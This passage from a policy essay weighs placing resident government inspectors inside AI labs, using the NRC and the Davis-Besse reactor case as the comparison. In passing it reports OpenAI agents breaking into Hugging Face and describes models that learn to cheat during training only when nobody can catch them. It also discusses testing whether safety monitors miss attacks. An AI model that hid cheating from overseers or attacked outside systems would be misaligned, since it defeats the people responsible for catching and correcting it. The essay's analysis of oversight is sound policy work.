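David Sacks makes this objection to Amodei's plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He adds that it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

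For inspectors, at least, the cost looks manageable. Ten inspectors paid as much as Anthropic's median engineer would cost about $5.6 million a year. That is more than a quarter of the revenue of a start-up with $20 million in revenue, but about 1.1 percent of $500 million, the revenue at which the heavier duties in California's SB 53 begin. A law could exempt companies below that level. Sacks's small custom models would mostly go uninspected too, although VandeHei and Allen point out that small models can also be dangerous, especially ones that anybody can download and modify.

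Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the related point that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. A leader gains if everyone has to hold their current position, so there is reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely. But a rule that suits Anthropic might still protect the public.

The threshold for blocking a model deserves more suspicion than the cost of inspectors. Anthropic's draft bill, which would override some state laws, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. If an inspector had found OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, the attack would probably not have met this test. The November essay uses the broader phrase "unacceptable risk to the public", though it also calls for a defined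 procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions.

A company can also capture individual inspectors. People who share an office and a canteen come to like each other, and an inspector may hope for a job at the company. The NRC's seven-year limit guards against the first problem. American banking law offers a precedent for addressing the second, since it bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from taking a job at a bank they examined.

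### Where the comparison is weak

Engineers know what temperature and pressure a reactor can stand, and its licence sets limits that an inspector can check against a gauge. AI models have no such agreed limits, and inspectors would run into the same disagreements over logs as outside auditors. Davis-Besse weakens this contrast a little, because the science was settled but the inspectors hadn't learned the relevant part. The NRC could fix that with training, and in February 2003 it ordered the owners of similar reactors to inspect their vessel heads, but an AI regulator might not know what to teach its inspectors.

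Reactors also change more slowly than AI models. The corrosion at Davis-Besse went on for years, so a better inspector would have had many chances to catch it. By contrast, OpenAI's security alert came two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A seven-year posting would cover several generations of frontier models, and what an inspector learned about the first would probably help little with the last.

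Pay is another problem. Most federal employees on the general scale can't earn more than about $200,000, little more than a third of what Anthropic's median engineer makes. A government could pay more, as it does for some doctors and financial regulators, but a developer can always raise its offer, and it would most want to hire the best inspectors.

Nuclear plants compete very little, so it does not matter much if an inspector moves from one to the next. AI companies guard the methods that put them ahead of their rivals. Rotating inspectors among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to keep them from becoming too friendly with any one company would make leaks more likely, because each inspector would carry one company's secrets into the next. Even in its voluntary scheme, Anthropic can redact information about model architectures and its customers from METR's reports (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє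 незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

These problems have partial solutions. CAISI and AISI could share a pool of specialists whom resident inspectors could call when something looked odd, so that each company would need only a few permanent inspectors. NRC inspectors already get this kind of support from regional and headquarters staff. The specialists could read sensitive logs on the company's own machines, in a secure room on site, and take no copies away. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets can already go to prison. But the company should not control what the inspectors write in their notes, because it could then withhold information from the government as well as from its competitors.

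Inspectors also need authority to order tests. An inspector who suspects that a monitor misses certain attacks could have the company stage a harmless one and see whether anyone gets an alert. Such tests would settle some disputes that reading the logs would not. Because they use staff time and computing power, a law might give each inspector a yearly allowance and require approval from the inspection agency's headquarters for tests that exceed it.

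Adding inspectors may help less than making them better at recognising danger. Suppose an inspector has a 90 percent chance of seeing a sign of danger, a 40 percent chance of recognising it, and an 80 percent chance of getting officials to act. The chance that all three happen is 29 percent. A second inspector who looks independently would raise the chance that at least one of them sees the sign to 99 percent, but the overall chance only to 32 percent. If better training or specialist support doubled the chance of recognising the sign, the overall chance would rise to 58 percent. The NRC's staff once proposed an extra inspector for every reactor unit because they wanted more confidence in the companies' safety performance. At Davis-Besse, someone who understood boric acid would probably have been more useful than an extra inspector.

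### What presence adds to testing

A resident inspector would know which models exist at a company, while a pre-release tester examines the model that the developer submits. An inspector at Anthropic could have told officials about Mythos Preview as soon as staff began using it, before the company briefed them. The inspector could also have asked about models that the company never planned to release.

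An inspector inside the company can also see how a model develops during training. Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine training runs, including unfinished versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and the rewards it received. An early version might cheat openly, and a later one might have learned to cheat only when nobody could catch it. A tester who saw only the final version could think it honest, but an inspector who had followed the training would know to check for hidden cheating.

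The other main benefit is that a resident inspector gets to know the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A resident inspector at OpenAI who read every security alert, as NRC inspectors read a plant's problem reports, might have connected the alert of 27 June with the outage a week later. But the inspectors at Davis-Besse had years of related signs in front of them and did not connect them.

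An inspector would still need the company's help to make sense of most of this. Engineers know which training runs matter, what an ordinary log looks like, and whether a strange result comes from the model or from a fault in the test. At Davis-Besse, the vessel head was under insulation in a highly radioactive area that people could examine only when the reactor was shut down, so the NRC relied on what FirstEnergy said it had found. AI inspectors could catch some lies by ordering a test or questioning employees separately, but they would have more trouble catching an honest mistake. If an engineer sincerely attributes an alert to a harmless fault in an experiment and the rest of the team agrees, the inspector would need an independent reason to doubt them before ordering the test that would prove them wrong.
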